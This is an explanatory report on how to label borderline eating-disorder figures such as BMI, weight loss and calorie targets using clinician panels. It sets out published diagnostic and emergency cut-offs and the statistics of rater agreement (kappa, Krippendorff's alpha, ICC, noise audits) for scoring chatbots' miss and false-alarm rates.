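# Clinician disagreement on borderline health numbers and how to score chatbots against it

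## Reported numbers, published cut-offs and what a label is for

People who want to lose weight, or who fear that they have lost too much, tell chatbots their height and weight, how many kilograms they have lost, how many calories they eat, and how many hours they go without food or spend in the gym. Many of these figures are ordinary, but some would lead a clinician to ask about an eating disorder, a mental illness in which disturbed eating, usually along with a preoccupation with weight, can do serious physical harm. Anyone who tests a chatbot on such conversations has to know which figures should have raised concern, and testers usually ask clinicians. Clinicians often disagree, especially about figures that are neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. Testers therefore have to measure how far the clinicians agree and score the chatbot fairly where they don't.

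In this report, a *reported number* is a figure that a user states about their own body, intake or exercise and that the chatbot cannot check. A *case* is a short user description containing one or more reported numbers. Testers show each case to both clinicians and the chatbot.

In an invented case, an adult tells a chatbot that she is 1.70 m tall, weighs 61 kg, has lost 8 kg in the past ten weeks and has a target of 1,200 kilocalories a day. She asks for a meal plan. The chatbot might write only the plan, or it might remark that she has lost weight quickly, ask how she has been feeling and suggest that she see a doctor. That remark is a *flag*, meaning a signal that a case is concerning, whether it appears in the reply or in an internal classifier that screens the conversation.

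If the case is concerning, the bare meal plan is a miss. If it isn't, the same plan is an acceptable answer to an everyday request, and the worried remark would have been a false alarm. Nothing in the reply settles which of these happened. What settles it is the *label*, the verdict of "concerning" or "not concerning" that testers attach to the case. It normally comes from a *panel*, a group of clinicians who label the same cases independently. With labels in hand, testers can compute two rates:

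- The *miss rate* is the number of concerning cases that the chatbot does not flag, divided by the number of concerning cases.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the number of cases not concerning that the chatbot flags, divided by the number of cases not concerning.

Suppose a panel labels 60 of 200 cases concerning, and the chatbot flags 45 of those 60 along with 28 of the other 140. Its miss rate is 15/60, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 28/140, or 20%. Testers need both figures, because a chatbot could avoid all misses by flagging every case or avoid all false alarms by flagging none. Both denominators come from the labels, so changing the labels can change the score even if the chatbot's replies stay the same.

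### The kinds of reported number

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The woman in the example has a BMI of 21.1, down from 23.9 ten weeks earlier. Clinicians interpret a child's BMI by comparing it with the BMIs of other children of the same age and sex, either as a percentile or as a percentage of the median, the middle value for that group.

Weight loss can be measured as a percentage of starting weight, here 8/69 or 11.6%, or as a pace, here an average of 0.8 kg a week. The two are easy to confuse. The user stated neither figure, so whoever judges the case has to calculate them. The average pace can also mislead, because half of the 8 kg may have been lost in the last fortnight.

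People usually report intake as calories per day, and a calorie target is weaker evidence than a record of what someone ate. They report fasting as hours without food and exercise as minutes or hours a day. They tell chatbots their resting heart rate more often now that watches measure it. A slow pulse may mean the body is saving energy because it has too little food, but trained athletes have slow pulses too.

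### Who judges the numbers

Dietitians are trained to compare what a person eats with what the body needs, and to recognise malnutrition. In the case above, a dietitian would want to know whether 1,200 kilocalories is what the woman eats or what she aims for, how active she is, and what the lost weight consisted of.

Physicians look for signs of medical instability, such as a slow pulse, a fall in blood pressure on standing, abnormal electrolytes or an abnormal ECG. The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine's *Medical Management of Restrictive Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Young Adults* (2022) lists paediatricians, family physicians, internists, nurse practitioners and, in some countries, psychiatrists among those who can do this work. The example gives a physician little to assess because it includes no pulse, blood pressure or blood test.

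Eating-disorder specialists, who may be psychiatrists, psychologists or therapists, look at the thinking and behaviour around the number. *Medical Emergencies in Eating Disorders* (2022), the Royal College of Psychiatrists' British guidance for patients who need urgent attention, includes physical state, mental state, nutritional needs, the patient's capacity and insight, and the social and psychological factors that shape the behaviour in its description of a specialist team. A specialist would ask why the woman wants to keep losing weight at a BMI of 21 and what happens on a day when she misses her target.

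These roles overlap, and the College expects each profession to learn from the others, but each starts with a different question. If testers ask a mixed panel only "is this concerning?", a dietitian may answer about nourishment, a physician about danger this week and a specialist about the likelihood of an illness, so they can disagree on the label even when all three are right.

### What the published documents contain

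Several official documents give a *cut-off*, the value at which a guideline or a clinician begins to call a number concerning. A tester might hope to use one of these instead of a panel, but the documents were written for different decisions.

Two are diagnostic manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current edition, DSM-5-TR (2022), keeps the DSM-5 (2013) criteria for anorexia nervosa. *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), from SAMHSA, the US government's mental health services agency, reproduces those criteria beside the older ones. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, whose current revision is ICD-11. Find-A-Code's *6B80 Anorexia Nervosa* reproduces the wording of the January 2026 release. Its companion entries, *6B80.0 Anorexia Nervosa with significantly low body weight*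 and *6B80.1 Anorexia Nervosa with dangerously low body weight*, split the diagnosis by weight.

The Royal College of Psychiatrists' guidance concerns emergencies and sorts findings into red, amber and green by impending risk to life. The College planned a review for 2025, but its web page *Medical emergencies in eating disorders (MEED)* still lists the May 2022 edition. *Refeeding Hypophosphatemia in Hospitalized Adolescents With Anorexia Nervosa* (2022), from the US-based Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine, covers a narrower danger, the fall in blood phosphate that can follow when a starved patient starts to eat again.

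NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, addresses who should get care. Dietitians use general criteria for malnutrition, such as the widely used set from the Global Leadership Initiative on Malnutrition (GLIM), an international group of clinical nutrition societies.

| Document | Purpose | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5, carried into DSM-5-TR (wording from SAMHSA) | Diagnosing anorexia nervosa and grading its severity | No weight cut-off for the diagnosis. Severity by BMI: mild 17 or more; moderate 16–16.99; severe 15–15.99; extreme under 15 | Corresponding percentiles |
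| ICD-11 (wording from Find-A-Code) | Diagnosing anorexia nervosa and grading low weight | BMI under 18.5 as a "commonly used threshold"; rapid loss, for example over 20% of body weight within 6 months, may stand in for low weight. Dangerously low: BMI under 14 | BMI-for-age under the 5th percentile. Dangerously low: under the 0.3rd |
| Royal College of Psychiatrists | Judging impending risk to life | BMI: red under 13, amber 13–14.9 | Percentage of median BMI: red under 70, amber 70–80 |
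| Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine | Anticipating low phosphate during refeeding in hospital | Not covered | Severely malnourished: under 70% of median BMI |
| NICE | Deciding whether to offer treatment | No single measure, such as BMI or duration of illness, should decide | The same |
| GLIM malnutrition criteria | Diagnosing malnutrition from any cause | At least one bodily sign (weight loss over a set period, low BMI, low muscle mass) together with at least one cause, such as reduced intake or disease | Written for adults |

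The Royal College also rates weight loss, heart rate, food intake and exercise. In a patient who is already undernourished, a recent loss of 1 kg or more a week for two consecutive weeks is red, and 500 to 999 g a week is amber. A waking heart rate below 40 beats a minute is red, and 40 to 50 is amber. Estimated intake under 500 kilocalories a day for two days or more is red, as is outright refusal of food. More than two hours a day of what the College calls dysfunctional exercise is red in someone malnourished, and more than one hour is amber.

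### Conflicts that purpose explains

An adult with a BMI of 16 has a low enough weight for an ICD-11 diagnosis of anorexia nervosa, if the other features are present. Under DSM-5 the illness would be moderate. In the Royal College's framework the same BMI is green.

These seem irreconcilable only when they are misread as three opinions on whether 16 is a worrying number. The College was assessing whether low weight alone puts the patient in imminent danger of dying. According to a footnote, its green band for under-18s marks a weight above which other measures may better reflect the risk, not a healthy weight. A tester who took green to mean "not concerning" would label many people with severe anorexia nervosa as fine.

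NICE's recommendation does not contradict other published cut-offs, because it rules out only one use of them, which is refusing treatment when someone's BMI is not low enough. Clinicians had been turning people away for this reason, and NICE wanted that to stop. Beat, the British eating disorder charity, welcomed the recommendation along with a companion one against using an absolute weight or BMI threshold to decide on admission. NHS England has since given similar advice for children, The Independent reported, saying that BMI centiles should not keep a child from receiving help. Under this guidance, clinicians can still find a BMI of 14 alarming, but they cannot use an unremarkable BMI as grounds for refusing treatment.

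Testers should therefore make the label's purpose clear in the question they put to a panel. "Would you want this person assessed?" and "Is this person's life at risk this week?" need different cut-offs, and the first seems much more relevant to a chatbot that talks to the public. The emergency figures are still useful as a minimum standard, because a chatbot that doesn't flag a number in the red column has failed whatever the label's purpose.

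### Conflicts that remain

Some cut-offs differ even when they serve the same purpose. DSM-5 and ICD-11 both use BMI to grade the severity of anorexia nervosa in adults, but the lowest band is below 15 in DSM-5 and below 14 in ICD-11. An adult with a BMI of 14.5 has "extreme" anorexia nervosa under DSM-5 but falls into the milder of ICD-11's two low-weight groups.

The manuals also differ on the upper weight limit for anorexia nervosa. ICD-11 gives a usual BMI threshold of 18.5. DSM-5 requires a "significantly low" weight in light of age, sex, development and physical health, so a clinician could reasonably judge one patient's weight significantly low at a BMI of 19 and another's not at 18. The difference is greater after rapid weight loss. Someone who loses 22% of their body weight in five months and ends at a BMI of 27 can receive a diagnosis of anorexia nervosa under ICD-11. Under DSM-5,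 the same person has *atypical anorexia nervosa*, which means the features of anorexia nervosa with a weight still within or above the normal range after significant weight loss.

The Royal College's framework states that no single parameter is an adequate indicator of overall risk and that a red in one row may not equal a red in another, yet it also states that a patient with one or more reds, or two or more ambers, should probably be considered high risk. The second statement is very nearly an algorithm for automating the labels. But many of the framework's rows need a blood test, a heart tracing or a physical examination, which a chatbot's user is unlikely to supply, so the rule can mark a case as concerning but can almost never rule out concern. The bands also have small gaps. For example, an adult BMI of exactly 15.0 falls between amber, which stops at 14.9, and green, which begins above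 15.

The evidence behind the figures is weaker than their precision suggests. The College acknowledges that the research is limited and that many recommendations rest on expert consensus, so the cut-offs are partly a panel's judgment. It also lists validation of the risk framework among the studies it would like to see.

Several reported numbers have no cut-off to compare them with. None of the cut-offs above covers hours of fasting. The exercise figures apply only to malnourished people, which leaves out a runner of ordinary weight who trains three hours a day. For intake, the College fills in only the red column, not amber or green, so a target of 1,200 kilocalories has no rating. "Rapid weight loss at any weight" is red, with obesity as one of the examples, but no figure defines "rapid". In a footnote, the College asks clinicians to assess people who are losing weight at a higher BMI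 for other signs of instability and for how they are losing it.

Nearly all of these gaps affect the woman in the example. Her BMI of 21.1 is not low in any document, and her weight loss of 11.6% is well short of ICD-11's 20%. Her rate of loss, 0.8 kg a week, would be amber if she were undernourished, which is part of what the clinician is trying to decide. Whether she might have atypical anorexia nervosa depends first on whether 11.6% is "significant".

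### Why "significant weight loss" has no figure

Beard and Waller (2024), in *The Thorny Issue of Atypical Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that DSM-5 has no precise guidance on how much weight a person must have lost, when the loss must have occurred, or how fast.

The manual doesn't explain this omission, but two facts make it less odd. First, atypical anorexia nervosa is an example in the category of "other specified" eating disorders, and it stays there in DSM-5-TR, as *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* notes. The clinicians who drafted the DSM-5 chapter used that category for conditions they thought were too little understood to be recognised as full disorders. Such conditions get a sentence of description instead of a list of criteria. Second, there was a general move away from numbers. SAMHSA's side-by-side comparison shows that DSM-IV has a figure beside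 its low-weight criterion for anorexia nervosa, and DSM-5 replaces it with weight "less than minimally normal/expected". It would have been strange to drop the number from the main diagnosis and add one to a subsidiary example.

Researchers have had to supply their own cut-offs for weight loss. Beard and Waller describe one group that proposed a loss of more than 10% of the weight before the illness, and two others that found significant eating disorder symptoms with a loss of only 5%. An Australian clinical guideline, *Management of eating disorders for people with higher weight*, gives 5% or more for adults when concerns about eating and weight accompany the loss, and says a smaller loss may count in adolescents. Another study used a fall of 1.3 BMI points. *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* (Beard, Wade and Waller, 2025) cites a review in which only 3 of 24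 studies reported their criteria. The cut-offs that clinicians propose vary at least as much as those used in research.

The choice of weight-loss figure affects whether many people meet the definition. In the study that used 1.3 BMI points, 1.9% of participants met the definition of atypical anorexia nervosa. When Wade and O'Shea dropped the weight-loss requirement, they identified a further 4.7%, whose impairment was similar to that of the people who had lost weight. This is evidence against using any figure, since it suggests that the requirement excludes people who are about as unwell as those it includes. *Time to revisit the definition of atypical anorexia nervosa* (Golden and Walsh, 2024) introduces a set of studies, most of which found few differences between the atypical and ordinary forms.

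The effect on a chatbot's score can be calculated from a hypothetical test of 100 cases that differ only in the percentage of weight lost. In this test, 20 people have lost more than 10%, 30 between 5% and 10%, and 50 less than 5%. The chatbot flags 18 of the 20, 9 of the 30 and 2 of the 50.

| Cut-off used for the labels | Concerning cases | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% lost | 20 | 2/20 = 10% | 11/80 = 14% |
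| 5% or more lost | 50 | 23/50 = 46% | 2/50 = 4% |

The chatbot's replies are identical in both rows, but it catches nine in ten concerning cases with the 10% cut-off and just over half with the 5% cut-off. Both cut-offs have published support, so a developer could defend reporting either result.

### Why the same number can mean different things

Even if everyone accepted a cut-off, it would not be enough to label a reported number, because the number's meaning depends on facts about the person that the user may not have given.

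A BMI of 17 would be low for an adult woman but normal for a 13-year-old girl, the physician Neville Golden writes in an editorial on atypical anorexia nervosa. He adds that a young person above the 5th percentile may still be underweight if they have dropped below their expected growth curve, and that methods for calculating an adolescent's expected weight vary widely. The Royal College says clinicians cannot apply adult risk figures to children without adjusting for age and gender, and warns that children's weight loss is often more acute because they have less body fat to draw on. Omitting the user's age therefore changes the case, and clinicians who assume different ages without saying so will disagree about it.

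The percentage depends on starting weight. Eight kilograms is 11.6% of the example's 69 kg but 7.3% of 110 kg, so only the first loss exceeds a 10% cut-off. Someone who began at a high weight can also lose a dangerous amount and still look well nourished on a BMI chart. Nutter, DaSilva and Saunders (2025), in *A Weight‐Inclusive Approach to Restrictive Eating Disorders*, review studies in which total and recent weight loss predicted physical and psychological symptoms better than weight at admission did. They conclude that a patient who appears overweight after rapid loss may be at higher risk of complications than one who is visibly underweight. They argue that weight should not be central to diagnosis, so they are not neutral about this evidence. The Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine is not making that argument, but its statement on refeeding also links greater or faster loss before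 admission to lower blood phosphate, whatever the patient weighed on arrival.

The rate of weight loss can distinguish cases with the same percentage and final weight. If the person in the example had lost the 8 kg over six months, the average would be about 0.3 kg a week, which is in the Royal College's green band. NICE's draft guideline, as reported in Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, also included a weight below the safe range and falling by, for instance, more than 1 kg a week as one of the factors to consider when choosing between day-patient and inpatient care.

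A reported number may also be wrong, and small errors matter near a cut-off. An adult of 1.70 m who weighs 53 kg has a BMI of 18.3, just under the usual ICD-11 threshold. If she reports 54 kg, it becomes 18.7. If she reports her true weight but takes 2 cm off her height, it becomes 18.8. Such errors may be innocent, and innocent errors can go in either direction. In eating disorders, however, there is reason to expect some errors to make the patient seem less ill. The Royal College warns that fear of regaining weight may limit a patient's capacity to describe their condition accurately, which can falsely reassure the clinician. It advises taking account of what parents or carers report, and a clinic can also weigh the patient.

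A chatbot has neither, and it lacks much else that clinicians use. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks that chatbots pose to people vulnerable to eating disorders. They report that clinicians rely on tone, personal history and body language to tell an ordinary question about diet from an attempt to keep an illness going, and that the same calorie figure may help one user and harm another. One of the experts, the psychologist Christine Peat, discussed a request almost exactly like the one in the example, in which a person wants to lose 20 pounds and asks for the best way. She said that a chatbot's answer might come straight from a respectable public health source, but the chatbot would still have no way to know whether the person already had disordered eating.

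A panel that reads the same few lines of text also lacks those cues. Its members fill in the missing age, history and motive based on the patients they usually see, and a specialist who treats anorexia nervosa every day may fill them in differently from a family doctor. Some disagreement would probably remain even with a fuller description. Winecoff and Klyman's experts differed on whether advice about losing weight is ever more helpful than harmful, and one more fact about the woman in the example would not resolve that disagreement.

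## How agreement on numeric cases is measured

Two clinicians who disagree about the woman in the example may be judging her weight loss or calorie target differently, assuming different ages for her, or using different meanings of "concerning". Testers can't tell which from her case alone, but they can find out by writing a series of cases that differ in only one number and recording where each clinician's answer changes.

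### Building a ladder of cases

A *ladder* is a series of cases that repeat the same short description while one reported number rises in steps. For weight loss, the steps might run from 2% to 20% of body weight, with most between 4% and 12%, because clinicians will probably disagree near the published cut-offs of 5% and 10%. The extremes are also useful, because a clinician who calls a 2% loss concerning and a 20% loss fine has probably misread the question.

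Testers can't change one weight figure and keep all the others fixed, because the figures are linked by arithmetic. Suppose every case describes the woman in the example, at 61 kg after ten weeks of weight loss. If she lost 5%, she started at 64.2 kg and lost about 0.3 kg a week. If she lost 20%, she started at 76.3 kg, with a BMI of 26.4, and lost about 1.5 kg a week. A clinician whose answer changes partway up the ladder may be reacting to the percentage, the pace or the starting weight, so testers have to say which of these they let vary. If they care about pace, they need another ladder with a longer period.

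The next step is to combine the ladder with a second factor, so that each weight loss appears at several current weights. In *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa*, 67 clinicians each read twelve short descriptions, which combined four weight losses (0, 5, 10 and 15%) with three current weights (borderline low, normal and high). Age, gender, eating behaviour and the duration of the problem were the same or nearly the same throughout. Without the second factor, a panel's cut-off would hold only for the one body weight the testers chose.

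Each clinician should see the cases in a different random order, as in that study. A 7% loss may look large after a run of small ones. If everyone saw the same order, this contrast would influence them all in the same way, and the testers would mistake the effect for agreement. An ascending order would also reveal the purpose of the test, and a clinician could pick a cut-off and apply it more consistently than she would in practice. Mixing in unrelated cases helps to hide that the numbers form a series.

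The clinicians must also answer without conferring. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) warns that when raters settle on a score together, the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one. Conferring would also erase the disagreement the testers want to measure.

Finally, testers should repeat some cases, preferably after the clinician has had time to forget them, and compare her two answers. The anorexia study used twelve different descriptions, so it can't show how often a clinician would have answered differently on another day.

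This design is close to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called a noise audit. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he described giving the same realistic problem to people who do interchangeable work and looking at how much their answers vary. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, so the method suits borderline cases such as a 7% weight loss. But it measures only agreement, so it can't detect when nine clinicians agree on a wrong answer.

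### An invented panel of nine clinicians

Suppose a panel of three dietitians, three physicians and three eating-disorder specialists judges whether each of ten reported weight losses is concerning, with everything else about the person held as constant as possible. The panel and its votes are invented. The *vote share* is the fraction of the panel that calls a case concerning, and a *split label* is one on which the panel is divided.

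| Weight lost | Votes for concern | Vote share | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4% | 1 | 11% | 8 |
| 5% | 3 | 33% | 18 |
| 6% | 4 | 44% | 20 |
| 7% | 5 | 56% | 20 |
| 8% | 6 | 67% | 18 |
| 10% | 8 | 89% | 8 |
| 12% | 9 | 100% | 0 |
| 15% | 9 | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 9 | 100% | 0 |

Nine clinicians make 36 pairs. When three of them vote for concern and six against, 3 × 6 = 18 of those pairs disagree. Across the ten cases, 92 of 360 pairs disagree and 268 agree, so the *percentage agreement* is 268/360, or 74%.

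Part of that 74% would arise even if nobody had read the cases. The clinicians voted for concern 54 times out of 90, or 60%. Two people answering at random with that frequency would both say "concerning" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both say "not concerning" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of cases. *Chance-corrected agreement* is agreement beyond this level. The usual measure for a panel is Fleiss' kappa:

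(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.744 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On a popular verbal scale, 0.47 is "moderate".

That word describes this panel poorly. Suppose each clinician is consistent, meaning that if she calls some loss concerning, she calls every larger loss concerning too. Each clinician then has a personal cut-off, recorded here as the lowest loss at which she voted for concern. The nine cut-offs are 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 10 and 12%, though the clinician listed at 12% may have drawn her line anywhere above 10%. The nine clinicians rank the ten cases identically and differ only in where they draw the line.

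Fleiss' kappa doesn't show whether each clinician's answers are consistent with one another, because it uses only the number of votes on each case and not who cast them. Kappa would still be 0.47 if the only clinician who worried about a 4% loss were also the only one who didn't worry about a 10% loss. Testers could resolve disagreement among consistent clinicians by agreeing on a cut-off with them, but no cut-off could reproduce the answers of someone who worries about a 4% loss and not a 10% loss. Testers should therefore keep every clinician's answers and look at them before calculating anything.

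### Which statistic suits which ratings

*Cohen's kappa* uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but applies to exactly two raters. It computes chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, instead of pooling their answers. If one clinician calls 70% of cases concerning and the other calls 30% concerning, chance agreement is 42% with Cohen's method and 50% with the pooled method, so the same answers give a higher kappa with Cohen's method.

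Both measures treat every disagreement as equal. This is reasonable for yes-or-no labels, but for ordered labels it ignores how far apart the answers are. If clinicians choose between "no concern", "mention it", "suggest an appointment" and "urgent", two who choose neighbouring answers are much closer than two who choose the extremes. *Weighted kappa*, which is also for two raters, gives partial credit for close answers. With linear weights, answers one step apart count as a third of a full disagreement, and answers two steps apart count as two thirds. With quadratic weights, the fractions are one ninth and four ninths. Testers have to report which weights they used, since the choice changes the result.

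*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for yes-or-no, ordered or continuous ratings, and for panels in which some people skipped some cases. On the invented panel it is 0.474, against 0.468 for Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated 81 combinations of panel size, number of cases, number of categories and strength of agreement, and found the two measures practically identical when no ratings were missing. When half the ratings were deleted at random in three of these set-ups, alpha was off by less than 1%, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% because it has to discard every case that lacks a rating. Clinicians who label cases between appointments will skip some, so alpha seems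 the safer default.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) suits continuous ratings, such as a level of concern from 0 to 100. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, and it has two main versions:

- Consistency = case variance / (case variance + leftover variance)
- Absolute agreement = case variance / (case variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

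Rater variance is the variation between clinicians' average ratings. Suppose one clinician rates five cases 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70, and another rates each case 30 points higher, at 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. The case variance is 562.5, the rater variance is 450 and the residual variance is 0. Consistency is therefore a perfect 1.00, but absolute agreement is 562.5/(562.5 + 450), or 0.56. If a rating of 50 or more counts as "concerning", the first clinician labels two cases concerning and the second labels four.

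Testers who want labels need absolute agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction for attractiveness ratings, where consistency is enough to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces but not to select faces above a fixed score. It also warns that Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic whose name is easily confused with Krippendorff's alpha, measures only consistency.

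Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions instead of choosing one in advance. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are systematically harsher than others. An F-test can confirm this by comparing the variation between raters' averages with the leftover variation.

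| Type of rating | Two raters | A panel |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if ratings are missing |
| Ordered grades | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal version |
| Continuous score | ICC for absolute agreement | ICC for absolute agreement, or Krippendorff's alpha |

Percentage agreement should be reported with any yes-or-no result because readers can understand it immediately. Geijer and colleagues suggest also reporting at least two chance-corrected or similar measures, which should support the same conclusion. They also cite advice that an ICC needs at least three raters and 30 varied cases. A single ten-step ladder has too few cases, but repeating it at three current weights would provide 30.

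Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, in which a computer draws cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping all the ratings of each case, then recalculates the statistic. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their simulations, these intervals were more reliable with five raters than with three, but no more reliable with ten. Redrawing the cases shows only how much the figure depends on the cases. For a nine-person panel, I would worry more about how much it depends on the clinicians. Redrawing them as well would show how much the figure might have differed with another nine.

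### Why kappa depends on the cases

Cohen's kappa can be low even when two clinicians nearly always agree. Suppose they judge 100 cases drawn from ordinary conversations, where concerning numbers are rare. Both say "concerning" in 2 cases and "not concerning" in 92. Only the first says "concerning" in 3 cases, and only the second does in another 3. They agree on 94% of cases. Each calls 5% of cases concerning, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37.

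If the same 94 agreements had split evenly, with 47 cases that both called concerning and 47 that neither did, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that it affects all kappa-like measures, so switching to Fleiss' kappa does not avoid it. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even fall below zero. In the example, if the two cases that both clinicians called concerning were instead cases that neither did, agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be −0.03.

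One response is to use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to percentage agreement. For the two clinicians with a kappa of 0.37, AC1 is 0.93. That may be too reassuring, because the clinicians agreed on only 2 of the 8 cases that concerned at least one of them. This disagreement matters to a tester who needs labels for concerning cases, and the low kappa reflects it better than the 94% agreement or the AC1 does. Reporting all four counts is most useful, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them.

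On a ladder, the testers themselves decide how many cases are easy. Take the nine invented clinicians, with the same personal cut-offs, and change only the steps:

| Cases on the ladder | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 5, 6, 7 and 8% losses | 47% | −0.06 |
| The original ten | 74% | 0.47 |
| The original ten, plus ten that worry nobody and ten that worry everybody | 91% | 0.83 |

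Nobody on the panel has changed their mind, yet kappa ranges from worse than chance to what the verbal scale calls "almost perfect". This is a strong reason not to compare kappas between studies that used different cases, and Geijer and colleagues advise against such comparisons except in broad terms. The personal cut-offs don't have this problem, because adding easy cases doesn't change them. Adding steps near the middle locates them more precisely.

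### Strictness, patterns and changes of mind

*Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book they wrote with Kahneman, separates three sources of unwanted variation in professional judgment. Its example is two judges sentencing the same ten defendants, but it is easy to apply to clinicians.

*Level noise* is a steady difference in strictness, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. If each clinician is consistent, all the disagreement in the invented panel is level noise. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measure it as the standard deviation of the raters' averages. The strictest of the nine clinicians calls 90% of the cases concerning and the most lenient 30%, and the standard deviation across all nine is 20 percentage points. Kejriwal and colleagues also found that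 noise in human labels could shift estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent, though their questions tested everyday common sense rather than clinical judgment.

*Pattern noise* is a difference between raters that depends on the case. Suppose one clinician's cut-off for concerning weight loss is 6% for someone now at a normal weight but 20% for someone at a high weight, perhaps because she regards most weight loss in heavier patients as a success. A colleague uses 10% for both. On a ten-step ladder at each weight, both clinicians call eight of the twenty cases concerning, so they are equally strict overall. They still disagree on six cases, the 6, 7 and 8% losses at normal weight and the 10, 12 and 15% losses at high weight. Testers can detect this pattern only if the cases vary current weight as well as the percentage lost.

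Sibony and Sunstein suggest asking the raters to rank the cases. Different rankings indicate pattern noise, which they say is the largest of the three sources in many settings. Ranking is a better check than the usual statistical split, which can mislead when the answers are yes or no. In the invented panel, the total squared variation in the 90 answers is 21.6. Differences between cases account for 11.4 and differences in clinicians' averages for 3.6, which leaves 6.6. A tester who took this remainder for pattern noise would think it nearly twice as large as level noise, although the panel has no pattern noise. The remainder appears because the calculation assumes a constant gap between strict and lenient clinicians, who in fact give identical answers at 2% and 20% and can differ only in the middle of the ladder. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas,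 2026) attributes 2.4% of the variation in physicians' yes-or-no grades of chatbot replies to steady strictness, and the same caution applies to that figure.

*Occasion noise* is one rater's inconsistency over time, due to tiredness, mood or time pressure. Measuring it requires the same rater to judge the same case more than once. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes an older study by Rutkow and colleagues in which surgeons judged the same written cases twice. For 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. Deciding whether to operate is different from interpreting a chatbot user's weight, but the result is a reason not to assume that a clinician's personal cut-off is fixed.

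Repeats also give testers a baseline for disagreement between people. If a clinician's two answers to a case are independent, two clinicians with identical tendencies will disagree as often as each reverses herself. Any disagreement above that rate reflects steady differences between them. In the invented panel, 26% of pairs disagree. If clinicians reversed 10% of their answers when they repeated the whole ladder, the other 16 points would be level and pattern noise. If they reversed 26%, they might not differ from one another at all. The repeats should cover the whole ladder because reversals are likely to be most common near a clinician's cut-off. Clinicians who remember their earlier answers will make occasion noise look smaller than it is.

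### Testing whether profession matters

Kahneman defined noise as *unwanted* variation, and said in the same interview that people with different expertise who each judge part of a problem should not all give the same answer. A difference between dietitians' and physicians' cut-offs may therefore be informative, and averaging the cut-offs would hide it.

The simplest test compares personal cut-offs across professions. Suppose the specialists on the invented panel are the three strictest members (4, 5 and 5%), the dietitians come next (6, 7 and 8%) and the physicians are the most lenient (10, 10 and 12%). There are 1,680 ways to divide nine people into three labelled groups of three, and only 6 of them separate the cut-offs this cleanly, so the probability of such a result by chance is 6/1,680, or about 0.004.

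Three clinicians per profession can be enough to show that profession matters, but only when the separation is nearly complete. They are not enough to show that any two particular professions differ. Six people can be divided into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of those put the three strictest people in the same group. Even a perfect separation therefore has a 0.10 probability of arising by chance, above the usual 0.05 threshold, however far apart the two groups are. With four clinicians per profession, the probability falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

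Detecting realistic differences takes many more people. The nine invented cut-offs have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. If cut-offs within each profession vary that much, detecting a 3-point difference between two professions with 80% probability takes about 14 clinicians in each, and a 2-point difference takes about 30. Comparing all three pairs of professions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false positive, raises the 30 to about 40. More cases can't substitute for more clinicians. The invented panel's 90 answers came from only nine people, so an analysis that treats them as independent will find differences between professions that don't exist. A mixed model, which estimates each clinician's own strictness along with the effect of profession, avoids this error and can also test whether professions respond differently to current weight.

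*Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* reports a calculation that 62 clinicians were needed to detect a small effect of weight loss or end weight, and 24 to detect a moderate one. Those numbers apply when every clinician sees every version, so that each clinician's answers are compared with one another. For profession, the study compared 42 therapists with 25 other clinicians and found no significant effect, but the paper notes that the sample might be too small to detect a small one. By the same arithmetic as above, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The "other" group also combined ten psychiatrists with nurses, social workers, students and one dietitian, so the result is almost no evidence on whether dietitians and physicians use different cutoffs.

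## What clinicians say about weight numbers

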